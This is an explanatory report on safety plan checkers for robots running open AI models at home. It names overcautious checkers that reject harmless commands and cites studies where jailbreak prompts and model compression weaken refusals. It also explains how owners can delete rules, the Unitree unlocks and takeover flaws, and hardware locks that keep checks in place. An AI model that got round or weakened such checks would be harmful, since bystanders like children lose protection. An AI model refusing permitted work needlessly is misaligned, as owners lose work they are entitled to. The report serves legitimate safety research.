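# When Owners Remove the Safety Checks on Robots That Run Open AI Models Locally

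## What a plan checker does, and why it matters who controls it

A plan checker is software outside a robot's AI model that accepts, changes or blocks a proposed plan before the robot acts on it. Researchers developed these checkers for robots that take instructions in ordinary words and decide what to do using a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Older factory robots needed them less. As Barez explains in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026), a factory arm repeated a fixed program, so engineers could map its path and put a cage or a laser tripwire around it. A robot that has to clean up a spill in an unfamiliar kitchen makes up its plan on the spot, so engineers can't map its path in advance.

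Some language models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download their trained parameters, run them and alter them. A robot with such a model on its own computer can plan without contacting the firm that trained the model. Whoever possesses the robot (here called the owner) then decides what software it runs, including the plan checker. But many of the people who benefit from the check are bystanders, people near the robot who neither own nor instruct it. The owner can therefore delete a check that other people need. Published work on plan checkers deals almost entirely with how well they catch bad plans, and very little with this problem.

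In a hypothetical example, a household robot runs an open-weight model locally. Every evening its owner asks it to carry a pot of boiling water from the stove to the table, and most evenings a child is playing on the kitchen floor between the two. The robot refuses. The owner can see that the child is well out of the way, has heard the same refusal about forty times, and wants the refusals to stop.

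### From instruction to motor current

Between the owner's sentence and the movement of the arm lie four layers.

| Layer | What it does | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The language model turns an instruction into a sequence of steps | Go to stove, grasp pot, go to table, put pot down |
| Plan checker | Software compares the steps with safety rules, given what is in the room | The route passes the child, so the plan fails |
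| Motion controller | Software turns each step into paths, speeds and forces | Wheel and arm movements that avoid the furniture |
| Motor drive | Electronics turn a movement command into current | Current in the motors |

Surveys divide the stack a little differently. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning module, a translation module that turns the plan into machine commands, and an execution module made up of the motors and grippers. A feedback loop reports the result of each action to the planner.

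A robot can have checks at more than one of these points. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for both a "decision gate" that screens plans and an "action gate" that limits the commands sent to the motors, because each catches dangers the other misses. The action gate can keep the arm from hitting the child, but it works with distances and forces and can't take into account that the pot is hot. The decision gate can consider the heat, but it is too slow to prevent a collision when the child suddenly runs.

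The danger of a plan often depends on the physical surroundings and hardly at all on the plan's wording. Barez gives the example of a robot pouring from a kettle, where the tilt, flow and trajectory are the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A chatbot can refuse to give anyone a bomb recipe, but a robot that refused every request involving hot water would be useless in a kitchen. A plan checker therefore needs a description of the scene as well as a list of rules.

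The checker also needs a plan it can read. Some newer robots use a single model that maps camera images and instructions directly to movements. If that model doesn't produce a written list of steps along the way, this kind of checker has nothing to check.

### How RoboGuard checks a plan

RoboGuard, from the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University, is a well-documented plan checker. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues first described it in 2025 and published the revised paper, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, in 2026. It works in three steps.

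Before the robot starts work, a person writes safety rules in plain language, such as "do not harm others" or "don't block exits". The same person also describes which commands the robot can carry out, such as going to a place or inspecting an object, and the format in which it stores its picture of the world. In the researchers' version, that picture is a semantic graph, a structured list of the objects and regions around the robot.

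While the robot is running, a second language model, separate from the planner, reads the rules together with the current graph and works out what each rule demands here. "Don't block exits", in a building with a hallway, becomes an instruction not to block that hallway. The researchers call this model the "root-of-trust LLM" and shield it from the user's prompts, so that wording which misleads the planner doesn't reach it. (The name has nothing to do with a hardware root of trust, which is a key or code fixed in a chip.)

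The second model writes its output in temporal logic, a notation for conditions on a whole sequence of steps, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A formula like "always not (carrying boiling water and next to the child)" is true of a plan if no step puts the robot in that situation. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) states that the notation covers sequencing, prohibition and obligation, which is most of what people want from a safety rule. The survey also notes that a plan can satisfy its formula and still miss what the user meant by safe, for instance when an assumption about the surroundings is wrong.

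In the last step, an ordinary program with no language model combines the formulas and translates them into an automaton, which is a set of states and a table showing where each step leads from each state. The construction guarantees that the automaton accepts a plan exactly when the plan satisfies the formulas. An accepted plan goes to the motion controller unchanged. If the plan is rejected, RoboGuard computes a replacement that satisfies the formulas and departs as little as possible from what the user asked for. In the kitchen, that might be a detour round the far side of the table, if there is room.

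Other checkers act at different points. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes the Safety Chip, which tests each action as the planner proposes it and removes any that would break a constraint, and SELP, which uses the formulas to restrict the plan while the model is still writing it. It also mentions a system by Gokhale and colleagues that learns new constraints from past mistakes and drops rules that trigger too often, as the tired owner in the kitchen wants to do.

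### How well it works against prompts

Ravichandran and colleagues tested their plan checker, RoboGuard, on seven harmful behaviours, including harming people and blocking emergency exits, with 210 evaluations for each attack. The attacks were prompt jailbreaks, wording that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The checker reduced the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%. When the attacker knew the defence and could read the checker's internal state, 5.2% got through. The researchers report no loss of performance on safe plans.

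Those are very good results, but later tests by other people were much less favorable. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six checkers on the same simulated household robot, using 300 unsafe instructions from ten categories of risk, including fire, electric shock and poisoning, under five kinds of attack. With GPT-4o as the planner and no checker, the harm occurred in the simulator in 47.74% of cases on average. With RoboGuard, the figure was 23.85%, although RoboGuard did not intervene in 82.05% of cases. Intervening in about 18% of cases can explain at most 18 points of that 24-point drop, so some of it must have another cause. EMBGuard, a classifier trained to spot danger, did somewhat better, with harm in 19.62% of cases in its best configuration.

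Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, tested RoboGuard on commands without jailbreak wording. It accepted 39 of 100 unsafe commands and rejected 21 of 83 safe ones. The comparison deserves some suspicion because the researchers were presenting a competing system, SafeGate, and reported that it accepted no unsafe commands on a benchmark they had created. But their diagnosis is plausible, since rules written in advance can miss hazards the writer didn't think of. In a smaller simulation, RoboGuard authorised 28 of 30 hazardous tasks, including every one in which the danger came from missing information or from the state in which the robot left the room. This limitation would also partly explain the gap between 2.3% and 23.85%, because the RoboGuard team tested behaviours that its rules covered.

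For the household robot, the 21 safe commands matter as much as the 39 unsafe ones. If a checker turns down a quarter of harmless requests, an owner has an ordinary reason to want it gone. It may also be slow: Wang and colleagues found that checkers that rely on a language model's judgement add the most delay. An owner who complains that the check is too blunt may also be right, because a refusal isn't always the safe outcome. Kim and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot mid-movement, still holding the pan. They would rather the robot kept further away (a metre, say, compared with 30 centimetres for an object that is merely solid), slowed down and put the pan somewhere else.

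### What happens when someone deletes the rules

Nobody in these tests could edit the checker. The strongest attacker the RoboGuard team considered could read the checker's internal state and write prompts accordingly. Wang and colleagues state that their attacker influences the robot only through instructions and can't change the model or the environment. That assumption is reasonable for an attack from outside, but it doesn't fit an owner who has the robot at home and knows the administrator password.

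The mathematics of RoboGuard makes it easy to see what changes. Suppose the rules lead to the formulas φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ for the current scene. The safety formula is their conjunction:

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

A plan satisfies φ_safe if it satisfies every formula in the list. The paper's safety theorem concerns the last step of the process and essentially guarantees that any plan the checker outputs satisfies φ_safe.

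Now let the owner delete the rule about hot liquids. One formula drops out of the conjunction, and every plan whose only fault was to break that formula now passes. Deleting a rule can never make the checker stricter. If the owner deletes all of them, n is zero, and a conjunction of no formulas is true of everything, because "the plan satisfies every formula in the list" can't fail when the list is empty. The automaton for this formula lets any sequence of steps through. The robot carries the boiling water past the child, or over the child, and the theorem still holds: the plan satisfies φ_safe, which is now simply "true". There is no error in the proof. It relates a plan to a formula, and it is silent on who wrote the formula. (A language model that receives an empty list of rules might still make up a constraint of its own, but nothing in the theorem depends on that.)

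An owner would have little reason to delete the whole checker. Removing or softening one rule would end the refusals about the pot and leave the rest of the checker running. A visitor who asked whether the robot had a plan checker would still be told, truthfully, that it did.

SafeGate instead blocks a task by default when it identifies a hazard that no safety template in its library covers, and it keeps the task blocked until someone adds one. Emptying the library would therefore leave the owner with a robot that does less. This is a better way to fail if the rules go missing by accident, but it does much less to stop an owner, because the owner can change the code that blocks these tasks and because SafeGate prompts the user to write the missing template.

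RoboGuard's code is also public. The software index ecosyste.ms lists it as a small Python project on GitHub, and anyone who installs it can edit it. The published version therefore has no defence against its own administrator, and the paper doesn't claim one. Publishing the code is still reasonable for a research project, because it lets other people test the claims.

### Three adversaries

For plan checkers, it helps to distinguish three people by what each can access, although writers on robot security often speak of just "the attacker".

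The person typing prompts can only talk to the robot. This could be a guest, a teenager in the house, or the owner when rewording a request seems quicker than changing the software. Barez reports that he and his colleagues got a range of AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things using only text and no hardware hacking. Plan checkers exist for this case, and all the percentages above are for software that remains as its developers left it.

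A remote intruder gets into the robot over a network and may be able to read or change its files. A plan checker alone offers little protection after that. But the owner and everyone else with a legitimate interest in the robot want the intruder out. The owner will usually install the maker's security updates, and will put the checker back after finding it gone.

The owner has the robot, as much time as necessary, and usually every right to be there. They can remove the checker without finding a weakness in its reasoning, and their motive may be innocent, such as getting dinner made. Others in the house are unlikely to notice a change in the software, and even less likely to reverse it. Owners of some robots have already taken control of software that the maker had reserved for itself.

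The field's usual terms obscure this third person. Huang and colleagues sort attackers by what they know about the system. A "black-box" attacker knows nothing about its internals, a "gray-box" attacker knows some of them, and a "white-box" attacker knows everything, including the model's parameters. They call white-box attacks the least practical kind, typical of malicious insiders or a complete leak. But when a robot runs an open-weight model, the parameters can be downloaded, so the owner starts with most of what a white-box attacker is supposed to have. The owner can also change the system, which a scale based only on knowledge doesn't capture.

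The design literature also overlooks owners who remove the check. Kim and colleagues want guardrails to be "non-bypassable", meaning that every plan and command from the robot's upstream software must pass through the guardrail before it reaches the motors. This stops the model from bypassing the check, but it doesn't stop a person from removing it. If anything, modular design makes removal easier, because if engineers can replace a guardrail without retraining the model, an owner can remove it without retraining too. The robot will still work as well as before, or better in the owner's view. *RoboSafe* (2025), which describes another checker, takes the standpoint of a user or deployer who can't modify the robot's model and wants protection from it, whereas a home user with an open-weight model can modify it and may not want the protection.

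Adding more checks is a natural response, and several of RoboGuard's developers recommend it for other reasons. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) calls for layered safeguards that take account of context. Co-author Hamed Hassani says in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that safety "can't rest on a single guardrail at the end". This is good advice for defending against misleading prompts, because wording that misleads one layer may not mislead the next. Whether extra layers also protect against the owner depends on where they are. Three checks on a computer that the owner administers are about as hard to remove as one, but a limit in the motor drive or a check on a machine elsewhere can be harder to remove.

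### Five views on what to do

People who take the owner seriously as an adversary, or who object to the word, have come to five main positions.

- Lock the check into the machine, so that the robot won't run, or won't run fully, once someone has altered it.
- Limit the body, so that a robot with no check at all still lacks the force, speed or power to do serious harm.
- Tie the robot to the maker's servers, so that the maker can withhold functions from a machine whose check is gone.
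- Leave control with the owner, who bought the machine and has good reasons to inspect, repair and change it, the plan checker included.
- Leave the machine open and let the law settle who is responsible when a robot that someone has altered hurts somebody.

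## Robots that run open models at home, and what owners have changed

Many owners of robots that run open models at home have no plan checker to remove, though people who argue about removing one assume that the robot came with it. By late 2026, a person who wants such a robot can choose from several free models, free software to connect them to motors, and a range of arms, wheeled bases and legged machines. Hardly any of these include a plan checker.

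### What people can build or buy

*LeRobot*, from the AI company Hugging Face, describes the usual routine for teaching a robot a task: the user steers the robot through the task, records the camera images and movements, trains a neural network to imitate the recordings, and runs the network on the robot. Hugging Face's free software library, also called LeRobot, handles most of these steps. It works with the SO-101 (a low-cost arm that users assemble themselves), LeKiwi (an arm on a wheeled base) and the G1 (a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree).

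Users can also start from a network that someone else has trained. The main ones are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and Capuano, 2025) describes a model small enough to train on one graphics card and run on a consumer card or even an ordinary processor. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained its π₀ and π₀.₅ models on more than 10,000 hours of robot data and released them in a public repository called openpi. It calls the release an experiment and warns that π₀ "may or may not work for you" on other robots. NVIDIA released GR00T N1.7, a humanoid model licensed for commercial use, in April 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026) and has since made it available through LeRobot.

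None of these models comes with a plan checker, and NVIDIA is the most direct about it. Its *Safety & Security* note on the earlier GR00T N1.6 warns that nobody has tested the model for critical uses that require functional safety, and leaves it to the user to "add needed guardrails or safety mechanisms" before deployment.

Adding one takes some work. Physical Intelligence's original π₀.₅ could predict the subtasks that make up a job. But according to Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, the public release left that part out, and the version people can download goes straight from images and an optional instruction to continuous movements. That leaves a checker like RoboGuard without any written steps to read. (NVIDIA advertises reasoning about tasks and subtasks in GR00T N1.7, which might give a checker more to go on.)

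*HazardArena* (2026) adds a separate judge model to four open robot models, including π₀. The judge uses the scene and the instruction to either allow the robot's movement or replace it with a command to hold still. It doesn't need a written plan. But the default judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, has about 32 billion parameters and would be hard to run on a home computer that can handle SmolVLA, so an owner could need a much more powerful computer for the check than for the robot.

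The robot models also refuse few requests themselves. Developers teach chatbots to refuse by rewarding the answers that people prefer. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) explains that this is harder with robots because physical trials are expensive and a robot that tries an unsafe action can do damage. Most of these models learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, and a demonstration of someone carrying a pot doesn't teach them when to leave it on the stove.

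### The limits that do exist

Many of the robots LeRobot supports share one safety setting, a cap on how far a joint may move in response to a single command. If a command exceeds the cap, the software shortens the movement. Hugging Face's *Robots*, the reference for these machines, lists the cap as off by default for the SO-101, the Koch arm, LeKiwi, OpenArm and Reachy 2. The settings for the Unitree G1 don't include such a cap, but the robot starts in simulation by default.

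Default limits have varied. An older LeRobot settings file for the ALOHA arms, which users could also edit, capped each motor's movement at 5 degrees per command, under a comment that users were instructed to read for safety. Some other limits are meant to protect the hardware. For example, LeRobot limits the SO-101's gripper to half its maximum torque to keep the motor from burning out. Robotics Center's *Safety Guidelines* warns that the SO-101's small motors can still apply enough force to injure someone, and tells users to set software limits themselves.

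Two open projects offer more protection. The OpenCastor project, which connects AI models to robot hardware, promises safety rules that settings can't turn off. OpenRAL, another open robot system, includes a "safety kernel" that blocks movements by default, screens short sequences of them for collisions, and supports a dead man's switch and an emergency stop. The kernel is much stricter than LeRobot, but it checks only movements, not plans.

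| System | Plan checker included? | Other checks or limits | Where they run | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, π₀, π₀.₅ and GR00T | No | None with the model | Nowhere until the user adds them | The owner |
| LeRobot with an SO-101 | No | Cap on each movement, off by default | The connected computer | The owner, in settings |
| LeRobot with LeKiwi | No | Cap on the arm's movements, off by default | The robot | The owner, in settings |
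| LeRobot with a Unitree G1 | No | No movement cap in the settings | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| OpenCastor | No | Priority rule, consent gate, speed limits, emergency stop | OpenCastor's own software | The owner, partly in settings and otherwise in the code |
| OpenRAL | No | Collision screen, dead man's switch, emergency stop | OpenRAL's own software | The owner, in the code |

Unitree's robots also run factory-installed software on computers inside the body. Published accounts of people unlocking or taking over these robots describe control of movement, cameras and speakers, but none mentions a check on the meaning of a plan. An owner can also add a separate computer. *Open-source ROS2 Brain for Legged Robots* presents BotBrain, a case with an NVIDIA Jetson computer and depth cameras that snaps onto a legged robot. Its designers published the hardware files and the code, so the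 owner can edit the software it runs.

### How a check goes missing

A robot can lack a working safety check because nobody installed one, because someone switched it off in the settings or rewrote it, or because a change made for some other reason broke it.

Usually, the owner never installed a safety check. A hobbyist who runs π₀.₅ on a robot arm hasn't broken a lock or deleted a rule. If the robot in the kitchen were a LeRobot project, it wouldn't have refused to carry the boiling water. A lock or law that deals only with removal would not affect this owner.

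An owner can switch off a check quickly without changing the rest of the software. With the ALOHA cap, for example, the user only had to change a number. Rewriting a check takes more skill, but an owner can limit the change to a single rule, such as the one about hot liquids. Open licences permit both. An owner who only wants the model to run faster may weaken its refusals unintentionally.

### What OpenCastor's promise covers

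OpenCastor's *Safety & Protocol 66* calls its central rule absolute and states that the rule "cannot be disabled by configuration" or by any request from another program.

Protocol 66 ranks a robot's activities by priority, with the emergency stop first, followed by safety messages, motor commands, background computing, and then chat and status reports. When a command comes in, the robot drops its background work within 100 milliseconds. If the kitchen robot is doing background work when its owner asks for the pot, Protocol 66 makes it start on the pot sooner, but the rule includes nothing about children or boiling water.

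OpenCastor's consent gate comes closer to a plan check. It can require explicit consent before any physical action, but the user can set it to "none". OpenCastor advises against doing so on a physical robot, but an owner frustrated by repeated refusals probably won't like approving every movement either.

The priority rule is part of the code, and OpenCastor's *The Universal Runtime for Embodied AI* lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone change the code and run the result. The promise covers only settings files and requests from other software, so it doesn't apply to an owner who edits the program. Owners can also change the "hard-coded safety layers" that OpenCastor advertises, because the project is open.

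The promise still has some value. OpenCastor uses robots' idle time to search 263,424 configurations for the best one, and applying the winner never changes the consent gate or the safety rules, so the search can't optimise the safeguards away. The promise also helps protect against a guest with the app, or an AI model changing its own settings. OpenCastor's documentation acknowledges part of the remaining gap, stating that no safety claim applies to an installation without the gateway program that enforces the rules.

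### Refusals lost by accident

Large models need a lot of memory and power, so people who run them on small devices usually make them smaller. They may skip some of the layers through which the model processes its input, remove individual parameters (pruning), or store each parameter with fewer digits (quantisation). Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, explain why this can affect safety. Engineers try to preserve the model's scores on ordinary tasks when they shrink it, but the parts that matter for those scores needn't be the parts that matter for refusing, so the smaller model can do just as well on every test the engineers ran and still refuse less.

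Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Riverside, tested one version of this in *Layer-wise Alignment*. They worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. Its image encoder processes the picture in 24 layers and passes the result to a language model. A device can save time by stopping the encoder early. The researchers tried this layer by layer, pairing harmful questions with harmless pictures such as a city skyline. One test set combined ten such questions with ten pictures, and a separate AI model judged whether each answer was harmful.

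LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers 64.6% of the time when averaged over all 24 layers, 75.4% over the first eight, and 48.5% over the last eight. Retraining the model to refuse at each layer reduced the overall average to 38.0%. On two other test sets, retraining reduced the average from 50.6% to 10.5% and from 62.7% to 42.4%.

After retraining, the model still gave harmful answers to more than a third of the dangerous questions, although the university's news article, *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring* (Bernstein, 2025), claims that it "reliably refused" them. The averages don't include a separate figure for the untrimmed model, so they don't show how much of the harm the trimming caused. The individual examples in the paper are clearer, because the full model refuses a question that the trimmed model answers.

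The results for the last eight layers are the most worrying for anyone running a model at home. When the encoder stopped in one of these layers, the model answered 74.1% of ordinary questions about pictures correctly. It was still usable, so its owner would have no reason to check whether it still refuses harmful requests. When the encoder stopped in one of the first eight layers, the model answered only 24.8% correctly, and its owner would soon notice that something was wrong.

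The evidence on other ways of shrinking a model is mixed. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026), pruning made models much worse at refusing once it had removed somewhere between 30% and 50% of the parameters. Quantisation to 4 bits, which stores each parameter less precisely, preserved refusals better. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites work in which quantisation sometimes made a model refuse more often. The findings also conflict on where refusals are located. Amit Roy-Chowdhury, the senior researcher at Riverside, told Bernstein that some skipped layers are essential for preventing unsafe answers. In the compression study, however, removing the 30 components that seemed most important for refusal did no more damage than removing 30 at random. If refusals are spread through the whole model, an engineer can't protect them by leaving a few parts alone and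 has to test the finished model.

Bachu and colleagues tested chat models on workstation graphics cards, so their percentages don't apply to robots. But trimming models is common in robotics. Shukor and colleagues built SmolVLA by discarding the last layers of an existing model. The risk is probably larger for robots that use a language model as the planner or as part of the safety checker. If an owner shrinks RoboGuard's second language model to fit on a home computer, the checker might still run but catch fewer unsafe plans.

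### The Unitree unlocks

The best-known case of owners taking control of a robot's software involves the Go1, a four-legged robot from Unitree. The cheaper versions were affordable for a robot of this kind, but Hackaday reports that Unitree said buyers could control only the expensive EDU version with their own programs. Owners wrote a free replacement for Unitree's programming kit. With it, a short script could make a cheap Go1 walk, turn or do push-ups, or set the exact position or torque of a single limb.

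The announcement, *Low Level hacked support for non EDU Unitree go1 dogs*, covers the Air, Pro and MAX versions. It celebrates the end of an "artificial pay for play limitation" and asks people to use the result responsibly. Neither account reports a response from Unitree. A commenter on the Hackaday article claims that the group later opened the cheaper versions of the newer Go2 in the same way.

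Unitree sold low-level control to anyone who paid for the EDU version, so this lock separated price tiers and can't have been meant to keep that control from people who might misuse it. A safety lock would withhold a function from every buyer, or release it only to those with the right training or equipment. The unlock shows that some owners will work hard to get functions they think they have paid for, and will share the result. It is much weaker evidence that owners would remove something that protects their children.

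The effects are harder to separate than the motives. A price lock may protect people by accident, because fewer people can send torque commands to a robot's legs. Those commands act below the level of a plan, so a checker that screens steps such as "go to the table" wouldn't detect them. An owner who gains low-level control can therefore bypass a plan checker without changing it.

### When outsiders get in

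Outsiders have since gained the same kind of control. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let someone within radio range take over Unitree's Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that a compromised robot could have infected others nearby. The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, and by their account the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

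A further weakness appeared in February 2026, when the Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE listed a fault in how Unitree protects its software updates (*CVE-2026-1442*, 2026). The fault appears to affect all the company's current products. It might let an unauthorised person alter an update that the robot would then trust, although nobody had published a working way to do this at the time. A lock can keep a plan checker in place only if it can distinguish the maker's software from an altered copy.

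In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed flaws that gave full control of the G1 EDU. Unitree handled this much better. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that the company had already fixed the part on its own servers in July, paid Laflamme $6,700, and on 1 September released new robot software that reportedly blocks the attack. Laflamme hadn't tested that release. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) found no confirmed fix on 28 August, so owners had a few days of uncertainty before the release.

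Unitree's security may not be typical of robot makers. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) finds that security differs greatly between makers and treats Boston Dynamics' Spot as the usual benchmark. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security firm Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to get. Those robots are also the most likely to end up in homes.

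A flaw that lets strangers into a robot can also give its owner a way to change it. When Unitree fixes one, the robot becomes safer against intruders, but the owner may lose that access. Owners sometimes want it for protection. Mayoral-Vilches said of these robots that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real".

### Has anyone been hurt?

None of the sources on these models, unlocks and takeovers describes an injury caused by an owner removing a safety check. But these sources are documentation, security research and technology news, and none was meant to count injuries, so they don't establish that nobody has been hurt.

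The closest thing to a systematic record is a database of publicly known weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software, opened in December 2026 by the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the group judged 81 of the 255 robot entries capable of causing serious physical harm, and that it presents this as its own assessment, without proof of actual attacks. Only 8 of the 1,134 entries assessed across the whole database required someone to touch the hardware. Such a database wouldn't include an owner deleting a rule on their own robot, even if the change injured someone, because the owner isn't exploiting a flaw.

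Documented cases of injury from a removed safety check are likely to be rare, because most of the robots in this survey never had a check to remove. Investigators would also have to find out what software was running when the injury happened, and the owner could have changed it since.

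## The case for locking the check into the machine

RoboGuard and similar checkers run on a computer that the owner administers, so the owner can delete them. A fairly direct remedy, familiar to people who build embedded systems (the small computers inside machines), would be to put the checker in a part of the processor that the administrator can't change, and to build the motor electronics so that they do nothing without the checker's approval. The owner could still choose the AI model, replace the operating system and run almost anything else, but couldn't change the checker or its connection to the motors.

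Most of the research behind this idea concerns drones, vehicles and industrial machines, and most of it is about keeping intruders out. *AliDrone* (Liu, Hojjati and colleagues, 2018) is especially relevant because it treats the owner as the adversary. It describes a way for commercial drones to prove that they stayed out of no-fly zones. A dishonest owner has "privileged access to the drone software stack", has physical access to the exposed hardware, and has a reason to lie about the route. Liu and colleagues therefore put the crucial step in a part of the chip that the owner's software can't reach.

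The same reasoning applies in the kitchen. The child on the floor has no say in what the robot runs, and a lock would protect the child even after the owner has lost patience with the fortieth refusal. The lock would work without an internet connection, and it could also catch accidental changes to the check. If an owner shrank the checker's language model to save memory, the robot would reject the smaller version because nobody had signed it.

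### Starting only signed software

The lock begins in the factory, where the maker stores a public key, or a shorter fingerprint of it, in the processor by blowing a pattern of tiny fuses that can each be blown only once. The public key can check signatures but can't create them. That takes a private key, which stays with the maker or whoever else signs the robot's software. The chip also holds a short start-up program in memory that nobody can rewrite. This program and the fused key together are the hardware root of trust.

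Some robot computers already have these parts. *SoK* (2025), a security review of humanoid robots, lists the start-up code and key fuses in NVIDIA's Jetson computers. Whoever blows the fuses decides whose software the chip will accept. The BotBrain add-on puts a computer from the Jetson family on legged robots.

In secure boot, the robot's start-up program checks the signature on the next piece of software and runs it only if the signature is valid. That software checks the piece after it, and so on. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, describes this chain as far as the kernel, the core of the operating system. A plan checker starts later than that, so the designer needs to extend the chain to cover the checker program, its language model and its rules. The rules would be easy to forget, but if the signatures don't cover the text file that contains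 them, the owner can delete the line about hot liquids and every signature will still be valid.

A signature check alone doesn't stop an owner from reinstalling an old version of the checker. Suppose the maker releases a version with a bug that lets most plans through, and fixes it a month later. The faulty version still has a genuine signature, so an owner who kept a copy could go back to it. To prevent this, the chip stores a minimum version number that can only go up, and won't run anything older. This also blocks owners who have good reasons to go back, for example because the new version rejects far more harmless requests.

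Secure boot checks software before it runs. Longari, Pozone and colleagues point out in *CyFence* (2025) that secure boot does nothing against someone who exploits a memory error in a program that is already running. A robot that stays on for weeks could therefore start with the right checker and later be running something else.

### Recording what started

Measured boot keeps a record of the software without blocking any of it. It relies on a hash, a short number computed from a file, which changes if anything in the file changes. Before each component runs, the software already running computes the component's hash and adds it to a protected register:

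new value = hash(old value, hash of next component)

If the register starts at m₀, the robot's start-up might look like this:

- m₁ = hash(m₀, hash of bootloader)
- m₂ = hash(m₁, hash of kernel)
- m₃ = hash(m₂, hash of checker)
- m₄ = hash(m₃, hash of rules)

Software can extend the register but can't set it to a value of its choice. If the owner deletes one rule, the hash of the rules changes and so does m₄. To hide the change, the owner would need a different rules file with the same hash, which is computationally infeasible to find with a good hash function. The order of the components matters too, because each value depends on the one before.

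The register can be used to withhold secrets as well as to keep a record. *It's TEEtime* (2022) describes a smartphone design that derives a key for each protected section from that section's measurement and a secret stored in the device, so altered software gets a different key. If a robot's checker needed such a key to approve movements, an edited checker could still run but couldn't approve any.

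Separate security chips often hold these registers and keys. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) prefers such chips for simple sensors that people have to trust, because simple hardware is easier to secure, but notes that the chips have limited features and performance. Those limits matter for a plan checker, which has to do much more than store a key.

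### A protected place to run

The checker could instead run in a trusted execution environment. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026) includes a definition of this as a "secure and isolated area" of a device's hardware. In ARM's version, TrustZone, the processor switches between a normal world, which runs Linux and the owner's programs, and a secure world. The hardware blocks the normal world from the secure world's memory, so even someone with the administrator's password can't access it.

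TrustZone is useful for robots because it can protect devices as well as memory. Longari and colleagues explain that a small processor treats each connected device as a range of memory addresses, so the designer can reserve those addresses for the secure world. If the connection to the motors is reserved this way, a program running in Linux can request a movement but can't command the motors directly.

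An operating system that decides when the checker runs can block it by never giving it processor time, even if the checker has private memory. RT-TEE, a 2022 design from Washington University in St. Louis and Virginia Tech, addresses this problem. Chenyang Lu, one of its developers, explains in WashU's *Zhang lab takes on cyber-physical system hackers* (2022) that controllers traditionally depend on the operating system's scheduler, which an attacker may have compromised. *Real-time Availability in Safety-Critical Cyber-physical Systems* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2024) lists the hardware that RT-TEE needs: a secure timer, control over which software can use each device, and a clock that the rest of the system can't alter. In one demonstration, an attack that slowed the processor pushed a drone more than 3 metres off course and into factory machinery. With RT-TEE running, the request to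 slow the processor was rejected and the drone stayed close to its path.

### Proving it to someone else

Remote attestation lets another person or machine find out what a robot started. The robot signs its measurement with a private key that never leaves the chip. A signed measurement alone would be easy to abuse, because an owner could save a good report, remove the check, and send the saved report to anyone who asked. The other party therefore sends a new random number n each time, and the robot signs both together:

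report = sign(m₄, n)

The recipient checks the signature, checks that n is the number it just sent, and compares m₄ with a list of approved values. A visitor's phone could do this at the front door. If the owner had deleted the rule about hot liquids, the report would show a different m₄.

*Privaros* (2020) applies the idea to delivery drones. A drone reports which privacy-enforcing software it is running, so that the place it visits can check before trusting it. The threat model includes a dishonest delivery company. But the standard report describes the software only as it was at start-up, and the researchers point to other methods for detecting changes made during flight. Attestation also only provides information, so it doesn't change what the robot does unless someone asks for a report and refuses entry to a robot with the wrong one.

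### The motor drive has to refuse

An owner can bypass every safeguard described so far by unplugging the robot's computer and connecting another one to the motors. An ordinary motor drive carries out any correctly formatted command, whatever its source. In *Ringmaster*, Habeeb and Chen (2026) confirmed a similar weakness on a drone they built. Without extra protection, any program on the drone's companion computer could crash the drone by sending the flight controller a command to shut off.

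For the check to bind the robot, the drive itself has to reject commands that the checker hasn't authorised. The maker could give the drive and the checker the same secret key. The checker would use it to attach a message authentication code, a short value that nobody without the key can forge, to each approved movement. The drive would recompute the code and supply current only if it matched. The drive would also need its own secure boot, or the owner could remove the test by installing new software on it. *SoK* already recommends authenticated start-up to protect humanoid motor controllers from this kind of reprogramming.

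This would also cover owners who never installed a checker. A bare drive from such a system would not move until it received authorised commands, so owners would gain no more by leaving the checker out than by deleting it. But hobby arms like the SO-101 have no such drive, and their owners could keep buying motors that accept commands from anyone.

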